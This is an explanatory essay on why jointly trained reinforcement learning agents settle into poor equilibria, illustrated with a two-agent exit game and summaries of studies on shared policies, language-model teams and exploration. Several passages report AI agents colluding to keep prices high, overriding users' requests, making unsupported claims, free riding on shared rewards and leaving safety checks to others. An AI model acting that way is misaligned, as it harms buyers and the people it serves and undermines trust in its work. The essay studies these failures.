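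Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such successes are unreliable. These methods treat the joint action that currently looks best differently from the rest, so the result can depend on which one looks best early on. Tao and colleagues call a joint action a stable point if it can still look best at the end of training that began with it looking best. QPLEX can have several inferior stable points. In some games, the best joint action isn't a stable point of WQMIX. A third method, ResQ, has the best joint action as its only stable point, but training can still lose it after finding it.

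Tao and colleagues' experiment with eight predators closely resembles collective early exit. At least two predators must act together to capture prey, and a predator that tries alone is penalised. All the methods did well when the penalty was zero. As it rose to 2 and then 5, the existing methods increasingly taught predators not to attempt captures, leaving returns near zero. WQMIX worked at moderate penalties, but only their own method did well at 5.

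Other recent results follow the same pattern. *Negotiated Reasoning* (Sheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which agents do badly when only one of them reaches a target. Five existing methods scored zero or less, while the paper's own method scored 4.8. In the repeated stag hunt in *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026), existing methods also tended towards the safer outcome.

Most of these comparisons come from papers that propose a remedy, which gave the researchers good reason to choose tasks on which older methods struggle. The 2020 benchmark is better evidence that the problem is general, because the people who built it weren't promoting a new learning method. Even so, many cooperative tasks don't have this structure. QMIX performs well in the StarCraft battles that researchers often use as a test, and Tao and colleagues attribute this to how little one agent's action in a single step affects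 the team's result.

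## How reinforcement locks a poor outcome in

Reinforcement locks two agents into exiting if their past rewards delay or prevent a return to staying even after staying has become the better choice. The fact that both keep exiting is not evidence of this, because each gets 6 by leaving and would get 0 by staying alone. An agent with no reward history that knew the payoffs and its partner's behaviour would also exit. Whether and how far past rewards keep agents exiting depends on the learning rule.

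### A remedy that comes too late

Suppose a designer can reduce the reward for exit. While partners stay half the time, staying earns 5 on average, so any exit reward below 5 makes staying the better choice. Once partners stay only 1% of the time, staying earns 0.1 on average, so the exit reward must fall below 0.1 for staying to be better. Cutting the exit reward from 6 to 4 at the start of training would have prevented the failure, but the same cut can't reverse it at the end because past reward has made exit so frequent.

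The designer may have little time to cut the exit reward. In the earlier example of two policy gradient learners, the probability of staying fell from 50% to 44% after one update, 34% after two and 8% after five. Cutting the exit reward to 4 lowers the staying threshold to 40%, so the cut works after the first update but not after the second. After the fifth, the exit reward would have to be below about 0.8 for the cut to work.

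This calculation also holds for agents that adapt quickly. Agents that remembered only what their partners did in the last few rounds would keep exiting after the late cut, because exit would still be the best reply to a partner that exits.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Random early events can lock an economy into an inefficient technology, which ordinary taxes and subsidies can't easily dislodge. The article *path dependence* gives the example of railway gauges, which are more useful to a railway the more of its neighbours use the same one. A railway whose managers saw the advantage of a better gauge would still lose its connections if it switched alone. Arthur finds that foresight can even strengthen the tendency to lock in, when adopters have rational expectations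 about what later adopters will choose.

### Rewards that accumulate

Some learning rules also make a poor outcome harder to leave. *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (Roth and Erev, 1995) describes a basic model in which an agent has a number, called a propensity, for each action. When the agent takes an action, it adds the reward to that action's propensity. It chooses each action with a probability equal to that action's share of the total propensity. The model reproduces two patterns that psychologists have observed in people and animals. Actions that led to good outcomes become more frequent, and learning is fast at first and slow later.

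Suppose an agent starts the exit game with a propensity of 5 for each action. If it exits, its propensity to exit rises to 11, and its probability of staying drops from 50% to 31%. If it stays and its partner stays too, its probability of staying rises to 75%. If it stays alone, nothing changes, because the reward is 0. No round reduces the propensity to stay, but each exit makes staying less likely by raising the propensity to exit.

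After 100 exits in a row, the propensities are 5 for staying and 605 for exit, so the agent stays 0.8% of the time. A successful joint stay would now raise that to only 2.4%. Even if the partner became perfectly reliable, the agent would need about 215,000 rounds to return to staying half the time, assuming each round changed the propensities by their average amount. Staying would be the better choice throughout those rounds, so the delay comes from the accumulated propensities rather than from the game.

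Roth and Erev also consider a version with forgetting, in which every propensity shrinks by 0.1% each round. The total then stops growing at about 1,000 times the average reward, so new experience always has some influence. In the example, forgetting shortens the recovery from about 215,000 rounds to about 5,000. A Q-learner with a fixed learning rate doesn't accumulate weight in this way, so Roth and Erev's flattening curve isn't a property of every reinforcement learner.

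Another version locks the agent in completely by dropping any action whose probability falls below 1%. In the exit game, the agent drops staying after 82 consecutive exits. Roth and Erev acknowledge that this rule can eliminate better actions and keep a worse one. In a third version, part of each reward also goes to neighbouring actions, so that none of them vanishes. With Roth and Erev's lower setting for this share, an agent that always did well by exiting would still stay about 2.5% of the time. But when its partner stays only 2.5% of the time, staying earns an average of just 0.25.

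Roth and Erev built these models to explain experiments with people, including a bargaining game in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. In all four countries studied, the most common first demand was half the money. By the tenth round it was still half in the United States and Slovenia but 60% in Israel. Simulations that started from each country's first-round behaviour diverged in much the same way. They show that reinforcement can keep groups at different outcomes of the same game because they started differently, although this game's equilibria differ in who gets more and so aren't poor equilibria.

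### Errors that the agent never corrects

A learner that avoids staying stops getting information about the reward for staying. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call the resulting bias the hot stove effect. Learners that repeat successful actions are biased against options that at first look worse than they are, particularly risky or new ones. These learners can look risk-averse without preferring safer options.

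The bias arises because agents correct overestimates much faster than underestimates. Take a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 that values exit at 6 and acts at random in 10% of rounds, so that it tries the action it rates lower 5% of the time. If it values staying at 8 but its partner always exits, it stays in nearly every round, and three disappointments bring the estimate below 6. If it values staying at 4 but its partner always stays, it needs four successes to correct the mistake, which take about 80 rounds to get. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extends the argument to learners like this one, which try the option that looks worse less often but don't abandon it.

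Denrell and March find that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias. Suppose an agent starts by valuing staying at 7. With a learning rate of 0.1, exit looks better after two rounds of staying alone. With a rate of 0.02, it takes eight rounds, which gives an untrained partner more time to improve. Slow learning also has a drawback, as Denrell and March point out, because the agent stays just as long with a partner that will never stay.

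The hot stove effect only partly explains why agents remain at "both exit." If both agents exit except for occasional exploration, each correctly estimates that staying is worth about 0.5, so there is no error for further sampling to correct. The effect matters early in training, when a few unlucky rounds can make an agent avoid staying, and again if the partner later becomes reliable.

### Why exploration rarely frees a pair

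Agents learn more about staying by exploring, but they need to explore at the same time. If each of two agents explores in 10% of episodes and then picks either action with equal probability, each stays in 5% of episodes, and both stay in one episode out of 400. With five agents, all of them stay in one episode out of 3.2 million.

Even when both agents do stay, failures usually outweigh the success. When an agent tries staying, its partner exits 19 times out of 20. If a Q-learner values staying at 0.5 and has a learning rate of 0.1, one joint success raises its estimate to 1.45. Raising the estimate above 6 takes nine successes in a row, and the chance of that with a partner that stays 5% of the time is about 2 in a trillion.

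More exploration doesn't solve this problem in the exit game. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) studies a smooth version of Q-learning with Boltzmann exploration. One of its examples is a stag hunt with the exit game's staying threshold of 0.6. Leonardos and Piliouras started the agents near the better equilibrium, raised the temperature, and lowered it again. The agents moved to the safer equilibrium and remained there. The paper proves that in such games, enough exploration by even one agent leads both agents to the risk-dominant equilibrium.

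In the exit game, for example, when both agents use the same temperature and respond to average payoffs, an equilibrium in which they mostly stay exists only up to a temperature of about 1.45. At that point they stay about 83% of the time. A slightly higher temperature removes this equilibrium, and their rate of staying drops to about 2%. Lowering the temperature again doesn't bring the rate back up. For a pair that already exits, extreme exploration raises the rate of staying towards 50% but never past it, and staying has the higher average payoff only when the rate exceeds 60%.

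Exploration can have the opposite effect when the better outcome is also risk-dominant. *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues, 2020) models a population stuck with a wasteful technology when a cheaper one would serve everybody better. The wasteful technology is worth using only if more than half the population uses it. In one example, its share had fallen to 69% when exploration reached a critical level, and a slight further increase reduced it to 15%. Exploration could then return to zero, and the remaining users still switched. Leonardos and colleagues propose that an authority could produce this effect by taxing all payoffs at the same rate, which makes agents care less about the difference between the technologies. In the exit game, the same tax would destroy any existing cooperation and would not create new cooperation.

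### Policies that are nearly certain

Policy gradient methods have another source of inertia. In the exit game, the agent stays with probability p, which is determined by a number θ. The average change in θ contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the agent stays half the time and about 0.01 when it stays 1% of the time. Leonardos and colleagues' equations for a whole population contain the same factor.

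Suppose the partner starts staying every time, so that staying pays 4 more than exiting. With a step size of 1, an agent that stays half the time moves to 73% in one update. An agent that stays 1% of the time moves to only 1.04% and needs about 30 updates to reach 50%. An agent that stays 0.1% of the time needs about 250 updates.

These figures are averages, but REINFORCE learns from individual rounds, so its updates are less even. At p = 0.01, with no baseline and a step size of 1, an exit changes θ by −0.06, while a joint stay changes it by +9.9. A single joint stay would then make the agent stay more than 99% of the time. But the agent tries staying only once in 100 rounds, and designers use much smaller steps to keep training stable. Large steps would also let a few lucky exits lock an untrained agent into exiting.

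Rewarding randomness keeps p away from zero and therefore preserves some ability to respond. It doesn't make staying worthwhile while the partner still exits.

### Tasks that end at the exit

So far, each agent has made one choice per episode. Suppose instead that the task has three rounds, and each agent can exit in any of them for a reward of 6. Neither agent learns whether the other has exited until the end. Each agent gets 10 if both stay for all three rounds, but an agent that stays to the end without its partner gets 0.

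A partner that stays 80% of the time in each round completes the three-round task only 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time. Staying to the end therefore earns 5.12 on average, less than the 6 from exiting. The partner would have to stay more than 84% of the time in each round for staying to be the better choice.

The problem is partly that the agent can't react when its partner leaves. If it saw the partner leave as soon as the round ended and could then leave with 6 itself, it would lose out only when the partner left in the last round. Its average reward would rise to 7.28, which would make it worth staying with an equally reliable partner.

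Early exit also prevents agents from learning about later rounds. Two untrained agents that stay half the time in each round complete the task once in 64 episodes. Once they have learned to exit and stay only 5% of the time in each round, they complete it once in 64 million. An agent still reaches the third round by itself once in 400 episodes, but its partner has usually gone by then, so it learns that finishing the task earns no reward. If later rewards count for slightly less than immediate ones, the best reply to such a partner is to leave in the first round.

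### One network for every agent

When agents share parameters, one agent's experience changes how all of them behave. Suppose two agents use REINFORCE with a step size of 0.1, and each stays half the time. In one round, agent 1 exits and agent 2 stays. With separate policies, agent 1's probability of staying falls to 43% and agent 2's doesn't change, because its reward was 0. With a shared policy, both probabilities fall to 43%. The effect of a joint stay spreads in the same way, so sharing speeds up learning in both directions, but it removes the chance that one agent remains reliable while its partner is still learning.

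Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied sharing on a larger scale. They placed 900 agents on a 30-by-30 grid, where each repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. All the agents used one deep Q-network, which took as input the agent's own last action and those of its neighbours. Each agent received 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A lone defector received 1 + D and a lone cooperator −D, with D between 0.1 and 0.4. The agents used Boltzmann exploration, with the temperature falling over 95,000 training steps. Weng and Lee then turned learning off and measured cooperation over 5,000 steps at a low fixed temperature, averaging over 30 random seeds.

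More exploration during training led to less cooperation afterwards, and the decline was greater when D was larger. Training remained stable and the estimated values stayed within bounds, but the difference between the values of cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero. Weng and Lee repeated the experiment with different network sizes, discount factors, loss functions, optimisers and amounts of stored experience, and with up to 2,500 agents. Some of these changes raised cooperation when exploration was low, but none prevented the decline.

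The main store of past experience held 90,000 entries, only the last 100 steps of play for 900 agents. Old exploratory rounds had therefore left the store long before the test, so the effect of early exploration must have persisted in the network and the behaviour it produced. Weng and Lee also describe a test with greedy action, but they give its temperature as 1, which leaves a lot of randomness under their formula. The main results, at a temperature of 0.1, are easier to interpret.

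When Weng and Lee gave the network both the current temperature and a measure of training progress, the decline disappeared, and cooperation even rose slightly with exploration. When the signals were given separately, the temperature helped a little at low exploration but did harm at high exploration, and the progress measure helped only in a narrow middle range. They conclude that without this information, the network can't tell whether cooperating neighbours are a sign of stable cooperation, as may be the case early in training, or a passing fluctuation among agents that mostly defect, as may be the case later.

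Their other remedy was to divide the agents at random into ten groups with one network each. At high exploration, this partly restored the highest D at which cooperation survived. But the cooperation rate that counted as survival was 55% for the single network and only 15% for the groups, because the groups cooperated much less to begin with. This is weak evidence that sharing a network causes the failure. A comparison with 900 separate networks would have been more informative.

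The study is also only indirect evidence about poor equilibria. Mutual defection in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma isn't a poor equilibrium. Agents that see their neighbours' last actions might sustain cooperation by retaliating, but Weng and Lee don't show that such an equilibrium exists. They do establish that exploration early in training can determine how agents behave long after the exploration has ended.

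### Agents that change their conventions

Groups of simple learners sometimes change their conventions, so reinforcement does not always hold agents to what they learned first. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) observed such changes among 24 agents, each with its own neural network and learning only from its own rewards. The agents gathered berries of five colours in a grid world, and each received a reward of 2 for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. They could also replant unripe berries in a different colour, and berries ripened faster the more there were of their colour. Every agent therefore did better if the group concentrated on a single colour, but the agents had different favourites.

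In one long run, 11 agents preferred red and the others belonged to three smaller groups. Each group first learned to plant the colour it preferred. Later the blue group began planting red, and then the yellow group did too, against their own tastes. They switched despite past reward for planting blue or yellow, and without any designer changing the payoffs.

The structure of the task probably made this easier than it would be in the exit game. One more red plant speeds up ripening a little even if nobody else cooperates, so agents can approach the better outcome gradually. They also eat red berries while still planting blue ones, so they keep learning what red berries are worth. In the exit game, an agent gets no reward for staying unless its partner also stays, and it learns nothing about its partner when it exits.

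Even here, the change depended on group sizes. With four groups of six, the agents kept replanting each other's berries and earned much less. One large group seemed necessary for high rewards, though it wasn't always sufficient. Populations that converged stopped when about 58% of the berries were one colour, because beyond that point each agent preferred to harvest and leave the planting to others.

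Other results from the same experiment look more like lock-in. When every episode began with only yellow berries, the agents left them yellow even if all 24 preferred red. An all-red field would have given each of them more, but an agent that replanted a few berries alone would have had a slow-growing patch. The starting field and the way berries grow kept the agents on yellow, even without a history of planting it. To test whether agents could switch quickly, Köster and colleagues drew the 24 players afresh each episode from 12 trained networks, so that the majority taste varied. The agents could change a convention over long training, but they didn't adapt to a new majority from one episode to the next.

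Xu and Zhao argue that some stable outcomes reflect unfinished learning. In their pricing simulations, frequent early exploration and the weight on future reward inflate the estimated value of low prices. A seller that undercuts its rival then earns less than it expected and goes back to a higher price. As exploration declines, both sellers sometimes return to the same high price by coincidence. The estimated value of that price rises while the estimates for other prices stay the same, and soon neither seller explores enough to discover that undercutting is profitable.

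This is the clearest case of reinforcement keeping a poor outcome in place, because the high price isn't an equilibrium of the sellers' game, and they refrain from undercutting only because of their learned estimates. Consistent with this, Xu and Zhao cite work by Asker and colleagues in which collusion disappeared when the algorithms also updated the values of prices they hadn't chosen.

The same treatment wouldn't move agents out of "both exit". If an agent learned after every round what reward staying would have brought, it would see zero each time while its partner kept exiting, and would have better grounds than before for exiting. However, it would notice at once if its partner began to stay. Unfinished learning can therefore explain why agents respond slowly to a change, but further learning wouldn't remove an equilibrium in which exit is the best reply.

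### Separating the two holds

An experimenter can measure how much reinforcement contributes by erasing one agent's learned values while leaving its partner unchanged, then repeating the test with a partner programmed to stay. The table gives the expected results for policy gradient learners in the exit game, with a step size of 1 and a partner whose behaviour doesn't change during the test.

| | Partner stays 1% of the time | Partner always stays |
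|---|---|---|
| **Trained agent, stays 1% of the time** | Continues to exit | Reaches 50% after about 30 updates |
| **Reset agent, stays 50% of the time** | Falls below 10% after 2 updates | Passes 90% after 3 updates |

With the exiting partner, the reset agent soon exits again even though it has no history of doing so, which shows that the game itself makes exiting stable. With the reliable partner, the reset and trained agents have the same reason to stay, so the difference of about 30 updates between them measures how strongly past reward keeps the trained agent exiting.

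Testing the pair for lock-in requires a change that would have prevented the failure, such as cutting the exit reward to 4. If the experimenter resets both agents after the cut, their probabilities of staying start above the new threshold of 40%, and they learn to stay. If neither is reset, both keep exiting. Resetting only one isn't enough. In the first update, the reset agent's probability of staying falls from 50% to 27%, while its partner's rises from 1% to 1.01%. A partner without a history would have had reason to stay, because staying with an agent that stays half the time earns 5 on average, compared with 4 for exiting. The actual partner responded too slowly because its policy was already nearly certain to exit.

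With deep Q-learning, the experimenter would also have to empty the store of past experience, or the new network would learn from the old one's rounds. Weng and Lee's setting would suit this kind of test. An experimenter could take a network that had stopped cooperating, keep training it with little exploration, and compare it with a new network trained the same way. If only the new network learned to cooperate, the difference would be due to what the old one had already learned and its resulting behaviour.

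## What agents trained together have been seen to do

None of the jointly trained groups described below learned to leave a task early together, but some settled into habits that look similar, such as staying silent, staying in one room or keeping a key that a partner needed. The researchers seldom tested whether such a habit was a poor equilibrium, but the rules of each task usually give a good idea of whether it was.

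### Crewmates that stopped talking and moving

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Liu and Xia (2025) taught small language models to play a game based on *Among Us*. Four crewmates and one imposter move around a grid of rooms, and only the imposter knows at the start who the imposter is. The crewmates win by finishing all their tasks or voting the imposter out. The imposter wins by killing crewmates until only one remains. When someone reports a body, every surviving player gets two turns to speak, and then they all vote on whom to eject. Each crewmate receives a reward of 1 if the crewmates win and −1 if they lose, plus more for completing tasks.

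When all the crewmates learned at the same time, they sometimes produced blank lines on their turns, so that only the imposter spoke, and then voted out whoever had spoken. They also learned to wait in the starting room, where they would either see the murder or notice who left and vote that player out.

Both habits were stable because the crewmates treated anyone who broke them as the imposter. If a single crewmate had spoken, or had left the starting room to do its tasks, the others would have voted it out, and the team would have been one player closer to losing. Each crewmate therefore did best to stay silent, or to stay put, as long as the others did.

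Waiting in the starting room looks a lot like collective early exit, since the crewmates abandon their tasks. But the crewmates won nearly every game with either habit in the first round of training, when the imposter's behaviour was fixed. No other equilibrium could have been much better for them, so neither habit was a poor equilibrium at that stage.

The habits would have become a problem later. Sarkar and colleagues train crewmates and imposters against earlier versions of each other, and an imposter that learned to keep quiet would no longer give itself away. The crewmates would then have no discussion to learn from, yet the first one to speak would still attract everyone's vote. The final crewmates, which do talk, win 51% to 56% of their games against imposters that have learned to beat them. If silent crewmates won less often than that once the imposter had adapted, their silence would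 be a poor equilibrium, at least for the crewmates. (Counting all five players, no outcome of this game can be worse for everyone, because the imposter wins whenever the crewmates lose.)

Sarkar and colleagues fixed this by stopping one crewmate from learning. They gave it a fixed model that had learned only to work out who the imposter was, so it didn't pick up the others' habits. The three learners could no longer assume that anyone who spoke or left the room was the imposter. If the fixed crewmate and the imposter both speak, for example, and the learners have nothing else to go on, voting for a speaker ejects the imposter only half the time. The first killing leaves three crewmates, so a wrong vote leaves two, and the next killing ends the game. The learners therefore do better by judging players on what they say and where they were.

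Freezing helps here because the frozen crewmate doesn't follow the habit. In the exit game, freezing one agent so that it always stayed would make staying the other's best choice, but freezing it after it had learned to exit would keep both agents exiting. The evidence for the fix is also informal. The paper's main text doesn't give the frequency of either habit or compare otherwise identical runs with and without the frozen crewmate.

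The crewmates failed in another way when their only rewards came from winning and completing tasks. Even models that could already identify the imposter soon lost the ability and voted for every player equally often. Because the result also depends on the other crewmates' votes, a crewmate can win or lose whichever way it votes, so the models learn little from any single vote. Random voting wasn't an equilibrium, though, because a crewmate that voted correctly would have improved its team's chances even if the others still voted at random. Sarkar and colleagues doubled the win rate by also training the models to name the imposter after each message, and by rewarding messages that moved other crewmates towards the right answer.

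### A key that nobody sees the partner drop

Malenfant and Richards, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, built a task in which an agent has to help a partner that can't see the help. Two agents in a grid world each have a locked door, and there is only one key. An agent gets a reward of 0.5 for opening its own door, and both get a further 1 once both doors are open. The first agent to use the key must therefore drop it so the other can pick it up. Malenfant and Richards call this a hidden gift because each agent sees only the nine squares around it, and an agent that finds the key on the floor can't tell whether its partner left it there.

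The experiment covered nine learning methods, each run with ten random seeds. Under every method, the trained agents ended up opening both doors less often than agents that acted at random. With IPPO, MAPPO and SAF, the agents still learned to open their own doors. With COMA, VDN, QMIX and QTRAN, they dropped the key less often than random agents did and also earned little from their own doors.

An agent that kept the key gave up reward and got nothing in return. The table shows the total reward of an agent that has already opened its own door.

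| | Partner would use the key | Partner would not use it |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent drops the key** | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| **Agent keeps the key** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Dropping the key is never worse than keeping it, and it is better if the partner might use it. Two agents that can both open doors but hold on to the key are therefore not in a poor equilibrium. Nor are two agents that leave both doors shut, because either could earn 0.5 by using the key itself. In the exit game, by contrast, staying is worthwhile only if the partner stays more than 60% of the time.

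Malenfant and Richards describe the difficulty as one of credit assignment, which means working out which past action earned a reward. They first told the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key, but this didn't help. When they then told each agent what its own last action had been, plain policy gradient agents opened both doors far more often than random agents, while COMA, MAPPO and QMIX still failed. An agent that remembers dropping the key can connect that action with the later reward, even if it never sees its partner pick the key up.

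The successful agents were still erratic. The reward for dropping the key depends on how well the partner uses it, and that changes as the partner learns. Malenfant and Richards derived a correction to the policy gradient that accounts for this change. With longer training, agents with and without the correction both reached fairly high success rates, but the corrected agents were steadier. The steadiest version used only the agent's own policy, not the partner's, but it requires the designer to know in advance which part of the reward is shared.

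From the outside, this failure is easy to mistake for lock-in, but here one agent could escape alone if it understood its own rewards.

### Four agents that kept talking

The four agents could also stay silent in Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), a tutorial on training teams of small language models. They all run on one model with 0.6 billion parameters. According to oaoage's *TRL* (2026), a Japanese summary of the tutorial, each agent holds a number from 1 to 99, and one of them must submit a sorted list of all four numbers. The team's reward falls with every token (a word or part of a word) that the agents generate.

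This task has a poor equilibrium in which no agent shares its number. If the other three agents say nothing, an agent that shares its number can't help anyone complete the list, and its message adds to the team's token use. All four would do better if they all shared, as long as a correct list is worth more than the messages it takes.

The trained team didn't end up there. Over 75 updates, its average success rate rose from 6.6% in the first five to 82.3% in the last five, while the tokens it used per problem fell from about 13,000 to about 8,000. The final version also solved 26 of 32 problems held out of training. An untrained team given eight tries at each problem, with only the best counted, succeeded 37.5% of the time and used about 103,000 tokens.

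The size of the penalty probably mattered. Suppose that a correct list is worth 1 and that a silent team never produces one. At the initial success rate, talking is worthwhile on average only if the total penalty for all the tokens is less than 0.066. A heavier penalty could have taught the agents to stay silent before they learned to communicate usefully. The exercise shows that a team can keep talking despite a penalty on talking, but it covers very few runs and doesn't show how large a penalty would have silenced the team.

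### A company of agents with one shared reward

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained larger teams on much longer tasks. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, and they divide the work through a message board and shared files. All of them run on the same 120-billion-parameter model. The training signal depends on how the team's total reward compares with that of other attempts at the same task. It is identical for every token that any agent produced, so an agent that idles while its colleagues succeed gets as much credit as they do.

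Free riding did not become dominant. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks not used in training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The share of team runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10% to nearly 60%. Sharing a model also did not lead to the kind of collapse that Weng and Lee saw among their 900 grid agents, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

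Part of the 5.5-point rise could come from a more capable individual agent rather than better teamwork, because the average includes the model working alone as well as teams of up to two, four and eight specialists. At the end of training, the largest teams beat the single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and by an average of 3.6 points across all 16, but did worse on several coding tests. Zarov and colleagues also made a single agent keep working until it had used as many tokens as the largest team. On the benchmarks where the team had done better, this closed about four-fifths of the gap, but the single agent took about three times as long.

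Several features of the training made it unlikely that the agents would all quit early. The specialists can't end a task by leaving it, because a run stops only when the chief executive finishes, the environment ends the task or time runs out. Specialists can wait for messages, but if all of them are waiting at once, the software wakes the chief executive. The chief executive can then restart the work alone, which neither agent in the exit game can do.

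The tasks also tend to reward unfinished work. Zarov and colleagues gave teams two hours per task at the start of training and gradually raised the limit to just over five. They concentrated on tasks where a team that runs out of time still gets credit for what it has done, such as the share of software tests its program passes. With partial credit, an agent loses less if its partner quits. If an agent that stayed alone in the exit game received 4 instead of 0, staying would be worthwhile whenever the partner stayed more than a third of the time. Zarov and colleagues wanted the time limit to encourage agents to work in parallel, and they don't mention teams that quit early when they describe it.

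Zarov and colleagues took precautions against teams that do nothing. In several environments where agents can lose as well as gain, they left runs that earned zero reward out of training, to "discourage inaction". This may be needed because doing nothing can score better than trying. Suppose that four attempts at a task earn −3, −2, 0 and 1, and that the attempt with 0 did nothing. The average is −1, so the idle attempt looks better than average, and training would make idleness more common. They also penalised teams for hiring fewer specialists than they were allowed. Avalon-M1 is therefore good evidence that a shared reward can train a working team, but weak evidence about what happens without such safeguards.

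### The same model in a stag hunt

Zarov and colleagues also tested saved versions of the model in games outside its training, including a stag hunt. Eight agents each choose stag or hare in three successive rounds. Choosing hare earns an agent 4 tokens of game currency whatever the others do, while a stag hunt succeeds only if at least six agents choose stag. All eight choosing hare is a poor equilibrium, because a single agent that switched to stag would hunt alone and fail.

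During training, the share of agents that chose stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of successful hunts fell from 2.97 out of 3 to 1.47. The share that mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff rose from 84% early on to at least 96% in the later versions, but the agents didn't talk more about their own interests. They also reasoned at greater length.

Choosing hare made sense for an agent once enough of the others chose it. If each of the other seven agents independently chooses stag 56% of the time, at least five of them choose it only about a third of the time. A successful stag hunt would then have to yield about 12 tokens for stag to be worth more on average than the certain 4 from hare. In one group, the first hunt failed because only four agents chose stag, and agents gave that failure as their reason for choosing hare in the second round.

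But the late versions didn't all end up at the poor equilibrium. If all eight agents had chosen stag independently 56% of the time, about 24% of hunts would have succeeded, but about 49% did. Some groups probably hunted stag most of the time while others mostly gave up on it.

This is the closest any of these jointly trained systems came to collective early exit, but it doesn't show that joint training was the cause. The model's weights did not change during the three rounds, so agents that turned to hare after a failed hunt were responding to what they had read, not to further reinforcement. There was also no comparison model trained on the same tasks with separate rewards or as a single agent. Another possible cause is a training rule that Zarov and colleagues used for some long tasks, such as trading, to make agents more risk-averse. That caution may have carried over to the stag hunt,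 but they didn't test whether it had. A more direct test would train agents together on the stag hunt itself and then reset some of them.

Two of the other games show why a fall in cooperation isn't enough to identify a poor equilibrium. In a public goods game, agents decide how much of their money to put into a common pot. Without punishment, this is normally a social dilemma, because an agent keeps more by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. Average contributions in this version peaked at 81%, fell to 31% and then recovered to just over 50%. When agents could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%.

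In the other game, eight crew members are running out of air, and two must leave and die for the rest to survive. With earlier versions of the model, enough of them left in time in every run, but with the final version, the crew failed to act in 2 of 30 runs. The agents that had drawn the losing lots mostly refused to go, and nobody took their place. This was a disaster for the whole crew, but it doesn't meet the definition of a poor equilibrium either, because the two who leave in the better outcome still die, so that outcome doesn't give every agent more.

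### Failures in teams that were not learning

Several recent studies found that teams of language models got poor results, but the models' weights were fixed during the tests. These studies, like Malenfant's query game, therefore can't show that joint reinforcement produced the behaviour.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of people who share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Depending on the model and the setting, agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other people's requests or made unsupported claims about them.

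Stalling in a larger team is consistent with a coordination failure, and appointing a leader and stating priorities clearly helped the agents that shared a budget. But separate agents also have a harder job than a single agent, which can see what everyone wants. Paliskara and colleagues prevented agents from placing food orders until they had read their messages, and this rescued more failed orders than retrying did. An agent can read its messages even if its partners don't change what they do, so at least some of these failures were probably not equilibria.

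Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which agents worked well when they could treat each other as tools, with clear requests and clear answers. The agents did worse when they had to deal with each other as equals with their own goals.

Letting agents coordinate has had mixed results. According to 冷眸 (2026), in *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, a Chinese digest of the research, 45 agents that shared a forum found 266 software vulnerabilities, while agents working separately found 21. The coordinated agents used about four times as many tokens and searched more widely. In the code that both groups had to search, they used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability. On tasks where one agent's work depended on another's, adding agents didn't reliably help, and some groups avoided conflict by hardly working together.

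Other failures in these experiments are less clear examples of poor equilibria. Similar agents made similar choices and got in each other's way. If one of them could have done better by choosing differently, the group wasn't in equilibrium. Some agents kept prices high without communicating directly, which harms buyers but can benefit the sellers. When the researchers spread information across a group, the best groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent that had all the information. As with the two rescuers who couldn't share their signals, that gap alone isn't evidence that the group had a better equilibrium available.

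*Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) reports a failure that depends more clearly on what agents expect of each other. In software and consulting tasks, agents in teams were less likely than single agents to check whether the whole system was safe, and more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as someone else's responsibility. Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help, but putting one agent in charge of safety did. The agents may each have left the check to the others. But if one agent's check would have caught the problem, any agent that cared about the result could have improved it on its own, so it wouldn't be an equilibrium for nobody to check in a team that shared that goal.

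## Ways to reach or restore the better outcome

Some remedies stop learners from settling on a poor equilibrium, and a few can also return agents that have already settled there to the better one. Two pairs of agents in the exit game illustrate the difference. In a new pair, each agent stays half the time. In a settled pair, each agent exits 95% of the time and stays only when it explores. Ordinary learners end up exiting in both cases because both pairs stay less often than the 60% staying threshold. A remedy has to lower the threshold below the pair's rate of staying or raise that rate above the threshold.

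### Giving bad news less weight

Optimistic learning gives good outcomes more weight than bad ones, on the assumption that partners' mistakes caused the bad ones. The extreme version is distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller proposed in 2000. According to Zhao and colleagues, the agent raises its estimates but never lowers them, and this leads to the best joint outcome in environments without randomness.

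In the exit game, such an agent never lowers its estimate for staying when its partner leaves, so even a pair that has settled on leaving recovers if both agents keep exploring. Both agents stay in about one round out of 400, and with a learning rate of 0.1, nine of those rounds raise the estimate from 0.5 to above 6. The recovery therefore takes about 3,600 rounds.

Hysteretic Q-learning is less extreme. It uses one learning rate for good news and a smaller one for bad news. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) places it between ordinary Q-learning and learning that ignores bad experiences altogether. Suppose the rates are 0.1 and 0.01, and the partner stays with probability q. The agent's estimate Q for staying levels off when its average rises and falls cancel out:

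0.1 × q × (10 − Q) = 0.01 × (1 − q) × Q

This gives Q = 10q/(0.1 + 0.9q).

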